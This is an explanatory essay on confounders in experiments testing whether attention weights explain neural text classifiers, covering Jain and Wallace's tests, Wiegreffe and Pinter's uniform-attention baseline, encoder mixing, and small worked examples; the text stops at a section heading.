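# Confounders in experiments on attention as explanation: whether the dataset requires attention, and what the encoder does to the weights

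## What do experiments on attention weights test, and what can mislead them?

Attention is a neural network component that combines a sequence of vectors into one vector by taking a weighted average. The network computes the weights separately for each input. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues introduced the technique for machine translation in 2014, and within a few years it was standard in models that classify texts, answer questions or translate.

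The weights were soon also used to explain the model's answers. Each word of the input has a non-negative weight, and the weights add up to one, so it is easy to shade the heavily weighted words in a text and read the shading as the reason for the model's answer. People still do this. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of how current language architectures fail, describes attention weights as a widely used practical tool for debugging despite the doubts about them. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents a model that predicts which laws apply to a legal case, with attention scores over the sentences of the case as its explanation.

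Since 2019, researchers have tested whether attention weights explain a model's output. They mostly either compare the weights with another measure of importance, or change the weights and measure how the output changes. Both kinds of test can mislead if the model could solve the dataset without attention, or if the layers below the attention layer have already mixed information from different words, so that a weight no longer refers to one word.

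### The standard attention classifier

Later researchers copied, extended or attacked the experiments in *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), and the model used there is the standard case. It takes a text of T words. An embedding matrix turns each word into a vector, which is the same wherever the word occurs. An encoder then turns the T word vectors into T hidden states h₁, …, h_T, each a list of m numbers.

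The encoder in their main model is a BiLSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory network), which processes the text once forwards and once backwards, carrying information from one position to the next. It is a contextual encoder because its hidden state at one position also depends on the words at other positions. A non-contextual encoder processes each word separately, for instance with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a short stack of ordinary network layers.

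The attention layer sits on top of the encoder and gives each hidden state a score φ(hₜ, Q), where Q is another vector, the query. Two scoring functions are common:

Additive: φ(hₜ, Q) = vᵀ tanh(W₁hₜ + W₂Q)

Scaled dot-product: φ(hₜ, Q) = hₜ·Q / √m

The model learns the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vector v in training. Jain and Wallace report generally comparable results with the two functions. A pair-sequence task has two input texts. The query Q comes from one, such as a question, and the model scores the words of the other, such as the passage that should contain the answer. A single-sequence task such as sentiment classification has no second text to supply a query, so the learned parameters alone determine which hidden states score highly.

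A softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

αₜ = exp(φ(hₜ, Q)) / Σₛ exp(φ(hₛ, Q))

For example, three positions with scores 2, 0 and 0 receive weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The layer multiplies each hidden state by its weight and adds up the results, c = Σₜ αₜhₜ. A final layer with parameters θ then computes the prediction ŷ = σ(θ·c), where σ turns numbers into probabilities.

The final layer thus receives only the vector c, and αₜ is the share of hₜ in that vector. *Warranted Attention* (2026) concludes that a high weight indicates the proportion read from an item, not how strongly the item supports a particular prediction. A hidden state can have a large share in c without pushing the output toward any prediction.

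### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be good in at least two senses. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often confuse the two and that this is dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in this situation, because it would convince the judge of reasoning the model did not use.

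They also describe a fictional system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users will do better at their task because the odd highlights put them off the wrong answers, but the highlights contain no information about how the model reached its decision. Users' approval or success therefore cannot establish that attention weights are faithful. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, keeps the same two terms and treats utility, which is how much an explanation helps someone towards a goal, as a separate quality. Her thesis includes attention weights among several methods for scoring input words, alongside gradients and the deletion of words.

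The experiments on attention are mostly about faithfulness. Nobody has an independent record of a model's reasoning to hold an explanation against, so every test has to assume something about how a faithful explanation would behave. Jacovi and Goldberg found three such assumptions in the literature:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
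- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

They do not endorse these assumptions, and they note that critics have had good reason to challenge the assumption of independence. Anyone who deletes the top-scored words and expects the answer to change still relies on that assumption.

### The experiments of Jain and Wallace

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction. Their opening example is a negative film review that a BiLSTM scores at 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive, with much of the attention weight on the word "waste". Moving that weight to "was" and leaving the rest of the model unchanged gives 0.01 again. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible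 for the same prediction.

They trained models on ten English datasets. Seven are for binary classification of a single text, two are for question answering, and one is for natural language inference, where the model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither.

To compare weights with other measures they used Kendall's tau (τ), which concerns order only. Take every pair of words in a text, count the pairs C that two measures put in the same order and the pairs D that they put in opposite orders, and leave ties aside:

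τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

A τ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no correlation. At τ = 0.4, the measures put 70 per cent of the pairs in the same order.

One comparison was with gradients, which give the rate at which the output moves when the input at one word changes slightly. Jain and Wallace cut the calculation at the attention layer, so that the weights count as constants. Their gradient therefore measures the effect of a word while its weight stays where the heatmap shows it. The other comparison was with leave-one-out scores: delete one word, run the model again, and measure how far the prediction has moved. For that distance they used total variation distance (TVD), which for two predictions p and q over the possible answers is

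TVD(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

With two classes this is simply the change in the probability of either class.

These are the mean τ values between attention weights and each measure for the BiLSTM with additive attention. Slashes separate the values for a dataset's classes or, for bAbI, its three subtasks.

| Dataset | Task | Mean length in tokens | τ with gradients | τ with leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
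| SST | sentiment of sentences from film reviews | 19 | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.34 / 0.33 |
| IMDB | sentiment of whole film reviews | 179 | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.30 / 0.31 |
| ADR Tweets | whether a tweet mentions a harmful drug reaction | 20 | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.29 / 0.40 |
| 20 Newsgroups | baseball or hockey | 115 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.05 / 0.14 |
| AG News | world or business news | 36 | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.35 / 0.32 |
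| Diabetes | diagnosis from hospital discharge summaries | 1,858 | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.44 / 0.38 |
| Anemia | acute or chronic, from discharge summaries | 2,188 | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.42 / 0.44 |
| CNN | missing name in a question about a news article | 761 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| bAbI | questions on short artificial stories | 8 / 67 / 421 | 0.23 / 0.17 / 0.30 | 0.23 / 0.11 / 0.31 |
| SNLI | natural language inference | 14 | 0.36 / 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.44 / 0.43 / 0.44 |

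The agreement is modest, and on 20 Newsgroups it almost vanishes. Statistical significance is a poor guide to its strength because it depends heavily on text length. When attention weights are compared with gradients, the mean τ is about the same for IMDB and SST, but the correlation is significant for practically every IMDB review and fewer than 60 per cent of SST sentences.

Jain and Wallace admit that how high τ should be is subjective. They also saw that a long tail of irrelevant words, in more or less random order, could lower it. They reply that the same noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, and it does not. Those two measures agree with each other better than attention agrees with either. The gap is more than 0.2 on average for leave-one-out scores and about 0.25 for gradients, although on SNLI leave-one-out scores agree no better with gradients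 than with attention. Even so, attention may pick out the same few top words as the other measures and differ only on the rest. In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) adds a more basic objection from later work by Neely and colleagues, that agreement is a sensible test only if one of the measures is already close to ideal, which nobody has shown.

The remaining experiments substitute new attention weights at test time, after the model has been trained with its own weights, and leave the hidden states unchanged. In the permutation test, Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights of each text among its positions 100 times, computed the TVD between the original prediction and each new one, and took the median. If the prediction depended on a few heavily weighted words, shuffling should change it substantially, because the large weights would almost always move to other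 words. For many texts, the median change was close to zero even though the largest weight was high. For the film review, the median change was 0.006.

A shuffle is blind, so they also searched for the most damaging alternative. For each text an optimiser looked for sets of weights as far as possible from the original set, and from each other, under the condition that the prediction moved by a TVD of no more than 0.01. For question answering the limit was 0.05, because small changes spread over many possible answers add up. They measured the distance between two sets of weights α and β with the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). With μ = (α + β)/2 as the midpoint between the sets,

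JSD(α, β) = ½ Σₜ αₜ ln(αₜ/μₜ) + ½ Σₜ βₜ ln(βₜ/μₜ)

The JSD is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum, ln 2 (about 0.69), when no position has weight in both sets. For many texts, the search found weights with a JSD close to that maximum. Very different weights were somewhat harder to find for texts with one dominant weight, but the trend was weak, and every dataset had texts where nearly all the weight could move elsewhere with almost no change in the prediction.

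Diabetes was the exception, but only for patients whom the model classed as diabetic. On their records, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search found only weights fairly close to the original ones. Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few words in a discharge summary are near-certain signs of diabetes. If the weight moves off those words, the average loses that evidence and the predicted probability of diabetes falls.

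Jain and Wallace (2019) concluded that standard attention modules "do not provide meaningful explanations", at least over recurrent encoders such as the BiLSTM. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation results convincing but objected to the rest. They argued that the attention layer was trained together with the other layers, so weights brought in from outside don't belong to any trained model. The search for alternative weights was also free to choose a different set for every review. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, and so 179 weights, which a binary classifier reduces to one number. We should therefore expect many different weightings to give the same number. A heatmap may also be a correct explanation without being the only one.

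They consider retrained substitution a fairer test. It replaces the weights in training as well as in testing, so the rest of the model can adapt to them. I think the objection about freedom is the stronger one.

An unchanged output is weak evidence when so many sets of attention weights could have produced it, regardless of what counts as a real model.

### Two confounders

*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the literature that grew out of this exchange. It found that researchers in separate areas seldom referred to one another, and that results varied with the task and the architecture. *Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026) still treats the matter as contested. Some of the disagreement is about what "explanation" means, but some may come from the experiments. Chaszczewicz similarly notes that with saliency maps, the gradient-based heatmaps used in image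 recognition, interactions between the method, the model and the task can confound a verdict on the method.

A confounder here is a feature of the dataset or the architecture that produces the observed result whether or not attention explains the model. In one of Jain and Wallace's examples, a bAbI story reads "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. The model puts its attention weight on "garden" in Sandra's sentence. When the search for alternative weights moves it to "garden" in John's sentence, the prediction changes by only 0.003. But the answer is "garden" either way, so the prediction might have stayed nearly the same for that reason alone, however well the original weight explained it.

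The dataset is a confounder when the model can solve the task without attention. If a classifier would do equally well with every weight fixed at 1/T (the uniform baseline), training does little to favour one set of weights over another, because a plain average of the hidden states already contains what the final layer needs. Shuffling the weights will then leave most predictions unchanged, and the learned weights may correlate poorly with any measure they are compared with. Both results correctly describe that model on that dataset, but they don't show what would happen on a task where the prediction depends on which positions receive the weight.

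The encoder is a confounder when it mixes information across words before the model applies attention. A heatmap shows αₜ over word t, but the model multiplies αₜ by the hidden state hₜ. With a contextual encoder, hₜ may hold information from anywhere in the text, so weight on "was" could bring "waste" into the average. Gradients and leave-one-out scores measure the influence of input words, whereas attention weights apply to hidden states, so a low τ between them may mean only that they rank different things. Moving weight between hidden states may also change the prediction little because several of them hold much the same information. Jain and Wallace suspected that the encoder had this kind of effect, since attention agreed much better with the other measures when they used a simpler encoder.

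Unfavourable results of this sort are still appearing. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the attention that small language models give to articles, prepositions and punctuation marks. They confirmed that the weight on those positions rose by 16 to 24 per cent, though only at a distance of five tokens, and found no reliable overall benefit in how the models used context. They interpret this to mean that such tokens contribute through what is computed in their hidden states, not through the weight they receive. If so, the result depends heavily on the encoder.

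Results that favour attention as an explanation need the same scrutiny. If removing the most heavily weighted hidden state of a BiLSTM makes the prediction collapse, the model needed that hidden state, but not necessarily the word at that position, because the decisive information may have come from a neighbouring word. The dataset can also make attention look like a better explanation than it is. When a few words determine the answer, as seems to happen with the diabetic patients, almost any reasonable measure of importance will rank those words highly. Attention and gradients then agree partly because of how the discharge summaries are written.

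In *CVTA*, Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026) built a model that forecasts irregular measurements, such as hospital patients' laboratory values and vital signs. On a dataset with 37 variables, they set the three largest attention weights to zero and rescaled the others to add up to one, which raised the mean squared error by 0.0417. Doing the same to the three smallest weights changed the error by about 0.00001. They take this as evidence that the weights are faithful.

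Removing the smallest weights is weak evidence by itself, because if those weights are close to zero, removing them barely changes the weighted sum, whatever the weights mean. The rise in error after removing the largest weights is more informative, although it varied widely. The error rose from about 0.0015 to 0.20 for blood oxygen saturation, but only from 0.0025 to 0.0036 for the liver enzyme ALT.

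The architecture supports their case because each variable has its own embedding and no encoder mixes the variables before the attention layer, so each weight refers to one variable. The result therefore does not carry over to a BiLSTM, which mixes its inputs before attention. The full model had a lower error than feed-forward networks that received the same summary of the patient's state, which suggests that attention was useful on this dataset. However, a feed-forward network differs from the attention model in more than its attention weights, so the comparison cannot isolate what learned weights add over equal ones.

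## How can one tell whether a dataset requires attention?

The most direct check is to remove the learned attention weights and measure how much the model's performance drops. Wiegreffe and Pinter did this for six of the datasets that Jain and Wallace had used, all of them binary classification of a single text. They trained the standard model, a BiLSTM with additive attention, then retrained it with every weight fixed at 1/T, where T is the number of tokens in the text. Retraining let the rest of the model adapt to a plain average of the hidden states. If a dataset requires attention, this uniform baseline should score clearly lower on it.

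They scored the models by F1 on the positive class. If a model correctly finds TP positives, raises FP false alarms and misses FN positives,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 leaves out the correctly classified negatives. This matters for Diabetes, where only 319 of the 1,614 test patients have the diagnosis and a model could reach 80 per cent accuracy by never predicting it.

A gap in F1 converts roughly into a number of misclassified texts, which is easier to picture. Suppose a test set has P positives and a model makes e errors on it, half false positives and half false negatives. The model then has TP = P − e/2 true positives, so F1 = 2TP/(2TP + e) = 1 − e/(2P). A gap of g between two such models therefore corresponds to about 2Pg extra errors. The last column below applies this conversion to the scores that Wiegreffe and Pinter report. The true numbers will differ somewhat if a model makes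 many more errors of one kind than of the other.

| Dataset | F1 with learned weights | F1 with uniform weights | Gap | Extra errors without attention (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 | 44 of 1,614 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 | 63 of 1,262 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 | 100 of 4,356 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 | 16 of 1,725 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 | 3 of 334 |
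| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 | 15 of 3,800 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention offers little or no improvement on SST, AG News and 20 Newsgroups. They judged AG News and 20 Newsgroups useless as test cases for the debate and dropped them from the rest of their experiments, but kept SST, which they called borderline.

Wiegreffe and Pinter don't give a threshold, and it is hard to find one that fits their decision to keep SST but drop AG News and 20 Newsgroups. The gap between learned and uniform weights is 0.009 on SST and 0.008 on 20 Newsgroups, and on each dataset the extra errors come to about 0.9 per cent of the test texts. Learned weights close about 5 per cent of the distance between the uniform baseline and a perfect score on SST, 10 per cent on AG News and 12 per cent on 20 Newsgroups, so by this measure SST looks like the weakest case of all. Wiegreffe and Pinter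 later found that the attention weights on SST changed surprisingly little from one random seed to another, and they took this as support for keeping the dataset, but stable weights aren't evidence that the task requires them.

### How large must a gap be?

A gap between two scores may come from attention, from the particular texts in the test set, or from chance in training. On 20 Newsgroups, the test texts are the main worry. The scores convert to about 21 errors with learned weights and 24 with uniform weights. Both models classify the same 334 documents, so only the documents that one model gets right and the other gets wrong matter to the comparison. In the case most favourable to attention, there are three such documents, and the attention model is right on all of them. If the two models were equally good, all three documents would still favour the same model one time in four. The evidence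 is weaker if the models disagree on more documents, for instance if seven favour attention and four favour uniform weights.

AG News has a smaller gap but a much larger test set. An advantage of 15 documents would pass the usual 5 per cent significance test if the models disagreed on fewer than about 60 documents. They could easily disagree on more, since each makes around 140 or 150 errors, but Wiegreffe and Pinter don't report the number of disagreements. Even if the advantage is real, it is 0.4 per cent, and a researcher still has to decide whether so small a benefit means the dataset requires attention.

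Chance in training is harder to see, because a single run doesn't reveal it. A network starts from random parameters, so a different random seed leads to a different trained model. Jain and Wallace reported an F1 of 0.81 on SST and 0.88 on IMDB for the attention model. Wiegreffe and Pinter reproduced the experiments with the same architecture, hyperparameters and data and got 0.831 and 0.902, which gives some idea of the size of the problem. These differences are about as large as the gap between learned and uniform weights on IMDB, and more than twice the gap on SST. The uniform baseline on SST also scores higher than the original attention model.

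Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, trained a BiLSTM with uniform attention weights and with learned ones, using three seeds for each. On IMDB, mean accuracy was 0.874 ± 0.011 with uniform weights and 0.872 ± 0.014 with learned weights, so learned attention no longer had an advantage. On SST, mean accuracy was 0.823 ± 0.008 with uniform weights and 0.826 ± 0.011 with learned weights.

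However, three seeds are too few to show that attention makes no difference. If the ± figures are standard deviations, as they are elsewhere in the paper, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference on IMDB runs from roughly −0.03 to +0.03, which includes the 0.023 gap that Wiegreffe and Pinter found. Neely and colleagues also removed texts of more than 240 tokens, which left about 78 per cent of the IMDB reviews. A plain average gives each word of a long review very little weight, so learned weights may help most on the longest reviews.

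A more careful comparison comes from outside language processing. In *SPD-MetaFormer is what you need for small-data brain decoding*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested two attention models, MAtt and GBWAtt, that classify recordings of electrical activity in the brain. On three datasets, they trained a version of each model with learned attention weights and a version with uniform ones, using ten seeds for every person in the data. They averaged the results over the seeds, then repeatedly resampled the people to compute confidence intervals for the paired difference between the two versions. Because both versions were compared on the same people, variation in how hard each person's recordings are to classify largely cancels out.

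The largest of the six mean differences was 0.36 points on a 100-point scale, in favour of learned weights, and all six intervals included zero. Wang and colleagues note that these are not tests of equivalence. An interval that includes zero means only that the data are compatible with no difference. To claim that attention is unnecessary, a researcher should first name the largest benefit too small to matter, then check that the whole interval lies within that margin. With a margin of one point, three of the six comparisons would pass. For example, MAtt passes on imagined movements, with an interval from −0.21 to +0.17. It fails on detecting error-related brain signals, where the mean difference is only 0.04 but the interval runs from −1.15 to +1.23.

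### What a small or large gap can mean

Even a precisely measured gap applies only to the model and dataset tested. In MAtt and GBWAtt, the learned weights were almost uniform, so fixing them at 1/T changed very little. Wang and colleagues measured the weights' entropy, which is highest when all weights are equal, and found it above 99.8 per cent of the maximum in every case. The weights were this even partly because the scoring function only produces scores between 0 and 1, so after the softmax no weight can be more than e (about 2.7) times as large as another. Since these attention layers cannot concentrate on one position, the results are weak evidence about whether concentrating would help.

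Wang and colleagues checked this by dividing the scores by a small number, called the temperature, before the softmax, which lets the weights become much sharper. They retrained the models at seven temperatures and chose among them using validation data. The chosen models scored between 0.95 points below and 1.28 points above the uniform baseline, again with intervals that all included zero. This makes it more plausible that the datasets contain little that attention can exploit, but the experiment used only three seeds, and the interval for MAtt on error-related signals extends to a benefit of 4.5 points.

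In text classifiers, the encoder can also make the performance gap between learned and uniform attention small. Wiegreffe and Pinter's uniform baseline still has a BiLSTM, which can do some of the selecting. It might learn to give unimportant words hidden states that the final layer ignores, so that the average mostly reflects the important words. A small gap therefore shows that this encoder followed by a plain average is enough, but the task may still need some selection.

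The same two sentiment datasets give a different result with a transformer. Neely and colleagues also tested DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model with attention in every layer. Uniform weights lowered its accuracy from 0.890 to 0.879 on IMDB and from 0.842 to 0.823 on SST, and both losses are larger than the spread between seeds. But DistilBERT also uses attention to pass information between words, and its pre-trained parameters come from training with learned attention. Making the weights uniform therefore damages the encoder as well as the attention, so the larger gap does not show that sentiment classification requires attention.

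The uniform baseline may score far below the attention model because no model with uniform weights could do the task, or because training failed to find one that can. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) raises the second possibility about its own experiments with uniform transformers. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the uniform baseline with hyperparameters that Jain and Wallace had found effective for the attention model, so the baseline might have done somewhat better with hyperparameters chosen for it.

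### Solvable without attention, or solved without attention?

The uniform baseline measures whether a model can learn the task without learned attention weights. It does not show whether a particular trained model relies on its attention weights, although people often read it that way, because the baseline is a different model with different parameters. Testing the original model requires substituting other attention weights into it at test time.

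Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, did both on the same datasets. Their main model for single-sequence tasks has a bidirectional recurrent encoder and additive attention, similar to the standard classifier. They replaced the attention weights with either uniform weights or random numbers rescaled to sum to one. They also shuffled the learned weights among the positions at test time only. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

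| Dataset | Accuracy with learned weights | Uniform, retrained | Uniform, test time | Random, retrained | Random, test time | Shuffled, test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 83.4 ± 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| IMDB | 90.7 ± 0.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −0.6 | −6.4 | −5.1 |
| AG News | 96.4 ± 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.0 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Yelp (ratings of businesses) | 66.7 ± 0.1 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −0.4 | −6.4 | −7.8 |

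Like Wiegreffe and Pinter's uniform baseline, the losses after retraining with uniform weights show that none of these datasets requires attention to any great extent. Vashishth and colleagues found far larger losses on tasks with two input texts and in translation. Substituting uniform weights only at test time also causes small losses on SST and AG News, but larger ones on IMDB and Yelp. On IMDB, the share of misclassified reviews rises from 9.3 to 10.1 per cent with retraining, but to 15.6 per cent without it.

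A second architecture, which applies attention first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences, gave similar results. With uniform attention weights, its accuracy on IMDB rose by 0.2 points after retraining and fell by 6.5 points without retraining.

A natural reading of the 6.3-point loss is that the trained model relies on attention, even though it could have handled the dataset without it. On this reading, the model learned to give some hidden states much more weight than others, and its final layer came to depend on that selection. Uniform weights then dilute the selected hidden states with everything else in the review.

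The final layer may also fail simply because it was not trained on plain averages. In training it received only averages computed with the learned weights, and a plain average can lie well outside the range of those inputs even if it contains all the information needed. Vashishth and colleagues explain the difference between their two experiments in a similar way, suggesting that the retrained models become more robust to the altered weights.

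An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose each review has 100 words, ten of which express an opinion, and the attention model gives each of those ten a weight of 0.1 and the rest zero. The final layer turns each word's hidden state into a number, takes the average weighted by attention, and calls the review positive if the result is above zero. The number is +2 for opinion words in positive reviews, −1 for opinion words in negative reviews, and −0.5 for all other words. With the learned weights, positive reviews score 2 and negative reviews score −1, so the model classifies every review correctly.

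With uniform weights, a positive review scores 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.25 and a negative one scores −0.55, so the model classifies every review as negative. The scores still separate the two classes perfectly, and moving the threshold from 0 to −0.4 would restore every correct answer. Training didn't remove the −0.5 for ordinary words because it had no effect on the output while those words had zero weight. A model retrained with uniform weights would correct for it immediately.

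Tests that delete words have the same problem. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, point out that a model's output may change after a deletion because the damaged text is unlike anything in the training data, not because an important word is missing. They credit this point to Hooker and colleagues.

The two readings overlap more than they may seem to. In the invented example, the model does depend on its attention weights, because they keep the ordinary words out of the average. But the size of the loss is a poor measure of how much useful information the weights selected, because it depends on how badly the final layer handles vectors it was never trained on, which could vary widely.

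The shuffled weights help a little to tell the readings apart. Shuffling leaves the average as concentrated as before, but accuracy still falls by 5.1 points on IMDB and 7.8 on Yelp, so flatness alone cannot explain the losses. However, the final layer may be just as poorly fitted to an average dominated by an arbitrary hidden state as to a flat one. A better check would be to switch the trained model to uniform weights, freeze its encoder and retrain only the final layer. If accuracy recovered, that would show that the hidden states already contained enough information and only the final layer needed adjusting.

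Small losses in accuracy at test time are also ambiguous, because accuracy changes only when a prediction crosses the threshold between classes. Substitution could lower the probability of the right answer from 0.98 to 0.60 without affecting accuracy. The small losses on SST and AG News are therefore compatible with large effects on individual predictions, and total variation distance is a better measure of reliance.

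In a network with several attention layers, the other layers may also compensate for the one a researcher changes. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an experiment on TabICLv2, a pre-trained network that makes predictions from tables of data. Forcing uniform attention in the first block lowered accuracy by an average of 2.3 points over 49 datasets, while doing so in the last block lowered it by only 0.2. Because these results are for single blocks, they don't show how accurate the network would be with uniform attention in every block.

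### Is attention "not explanation if you don't need it"?

Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that if an attention model does no better than a very simple alternative, its extra capacity is going unused and its weights should not be treated as an explanation. They sum up this baseline as "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". In their conference talk on the paper, they list necessity for good performance as the first of three requirements that attention should meet to be a faithful explanation, and they advise researchers to study models and tasks where attention is necessary.

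This is sound advice for choosing test cases, because training is unlikely to favour informative weights on a dataset that a model can handle without them. For this reason, Vashishth and colleagues warn that text classification may be a poor basis for judging attention, and Bastings and Filippova agree that findings from it may not carry over to tasks where attention is crucial.

The slogan is too strong as a claim about explanation. Faithfulness concerns how a particular model reached its answer. A model may have relied on attention even if another model succeeds without it, and attention would then explain how the first model reached its answer.

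Suppose a classifier sorts articles into hockey and baseball. Each article has 100 words, ten of which clearly belong to its sport. The encoder is non-contextual, so each weight refers to only one word. The final layer adds up the weighted contributions, with +4 for a hockey word, −4 for a baseball word and 0 for any other, and turns the total into a probability of hockey. Uniform weights give a total of +0.4 for each hockey article and −0.4 for each baseball article, so they classify every article correctly. By the uniform-baseline test, this dataset does not require attention.

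Now suppose the trained attention model puts a weight of 0.95 on "goalie" in one article and divides the rest among the other 99 words. The total is about 3.8 and the probability of hockey about 0.98. If the large weight moves to "the", the probability falls to about 0.51. This model's confidence comes almost entirely from the weight on "goalie", so a heatmap that highlights the word describes the computation correctly. A different model could have classified the article from the nine other hockey words, which this one hardly used.

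Neely and colleagues point out, in discussing their own baseline, that a BiLSTM may solve a task differently depending on whether it has learned attention, so claims about interpretability remain possible even when attention does not improve performance. IMDB is the most likely example among the datasets here, because its loss is small after retraining and much larger at test time, though the unfamiliar input may account for some of the larger loss.

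The distinction affects what researchers should do with a dataset that fails the uniform baseline. Dropping the dataset makes sense if they want to know whether attention can be a faithful explanation under good conditions. But people also read heatmaps from classifiers that never needed attention, usually without anyone having trained a uniform baseline. How attention behaves on 20 Newsgroups is what matters to these readers. If shuffling the weights there leaves a prediction unchanged, the heatmap does not explain that prediction, even if the task is easy.

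Excluding a dataset because attention doesn't help on it may be justified, but it also limits the conclusion to datasets on which attention helps. Jain and Wallace's weakest correlations came from 20 Newsgroups, so excluding it removes the least favourable case for attention along with the least informative one. When the gap is as uncertain as three documents in 334, it is safer to keep the dataset and report its results separately, with the baseline's confidence interval.

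## Why do some tasks require attention and others not?

With uniform weights, the final layer of the standard classifier computes

θ·c = (1/T) Σₜ θ·hₜ

so every hidden state adds its own amount and the prediction depends only on the total. This is enough when each word carries some evidence by itself and the evidence adds up. A film review usually repeats its verdict in several places, and a model that sums praise and complaint can classify it without picking out any particular word.

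In question answering, the relevant part of a text depends on the question. In a bAbI story, "Where is Sandra?" and "Where is John?" depend on different sentences. A model can use the question to select the right sentence. Without selection, its average of the story has to preserve each person's location separately, because the same average is used for every question.

### Counting and looking up

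An experiment in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (October 2026) isolates the effect of removing attention's ability to select. Each input is a list of 2ᵐ key-value pairs in random order. The keys are all the possible strings of m binary digits, each appearing once, and each value is +1 or −1. A query at the end repeats one of the keys, and the model must output that key's value. The experimenters trained small transformers with learned softmax attention and others whose attention always averages evenly over the preceding positions. They used two sizes, one with a single layer and a single attention head and one with four layers and 256-dimensional hidden states, and ran every combination with five seeds.

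Softmax attention reached 100 per cent accuracy in every run, for lists of 4 to 64 items. With uniform attention, the larger model scored 100 per cent on lists of four items and the smaller model scored 90 per cent, but both scored only about 55 per cent on lists of 64, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

The extra five points may come from counting, since a plain average preserves information about how often each value occurs. In a random list of 64 values, the more common value makes up about 55 per cent of the list on average, so a model that ignored the query and always answered with that value would score about 55 per cent.

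The paper also gives a hand-built softmax solution. Each item's score is proportional to the number of digits where its key agrees with the query minus the number where it disagrees. With 64 items, the matching item receives a weight of about 0.42 and the other 63 share about 0.16. The query's own position takes the rest but contributes nothing to the weighted average, so the average always has the sign of the right answer.

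A uniform average cannot adapt to the query. A list of L items has 2ᴸ possible sets of values. If two different sets produced the same averages, the model would answer every query identically for both, and it would be wrong about some key on which they differ. The averages must therefore be able to take at least 2ᴸ distinct values. For a network with D layers that stores numbers with p bits, this leads to a minimum width (the count of numbers in a hidden state) of roughly

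d ≥ 2ᵐ / (D(p + m))

The minimum grows exponentially with m, whereas the softmax solution needs a width of only m + 2.

However, this bound does not explain the failure at 64 items. With four layers and 16-bit numbers, the bound is below 1, and the larger model had a width of 256. Even the obvious solution of reserving one number for each key needs a width of only about 64. The larger model probably had room for a solution that training did not find, and the paper lists the difficulty of learning as a possible cause. A large loss with uniform weights may therefore mean that selection makes a task much easier to learn, even if the task is possible without it.

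### A relation between two inputs may need no selection

A task can depend on how two inputs relate and still not require attention. *Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026) describes one such task, based on transitive inference: if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. The symbols form several separate chains, and the task is to decide whether the first of two given symbols leads to the second. In the false examples the two symbols always come from different chains, so it is enough to recognise whether both belong to the same chain.

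The model was a transformer with one layer, one attention head and an MLP after the attention. After training, its attention weights were close to uniform, with about half on each symbol.

The MLP can do the comparison from the plain average. Suppose one of its units assigns +1 to every symbol in half of the chains and −1 to every symbol in the other half, and is active only when the two symbols' numbers have a positive sum. If there are many chains, the unit is active for half of the pairs from a single chain but only a quarter of the pairs from different chains. Enough units with different splits of the chains can distinguish the two kinds of pairs. Tong and colleagues derive this arrangement under simplifying assumptions, and the weights of their trained models resemble it.

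Tong and colleagues conjecture that uniform attention is also the best choice here. Each symbol is equally likely to appear in either position and in a true or a false pair, so extra weight on one position would make some examples easier to classify and others harder. They support the conjecture with measurements of trained models but do not prove it. If they are right, an even heatmap would be correct, because the answer depends equally on both symbols.

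Averaging does require more width as the input grows. In another version of the task, the input also listed all the other symbols in the second symbol's chain. The weights again stayed close to uniform, so the symbol that mattered made up a smaller part of the average as the chain grew. Doubling the chain's length then required about four times the width, compared with twice the width when the input had only two symbols.

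### Is attention without a query only a gate?

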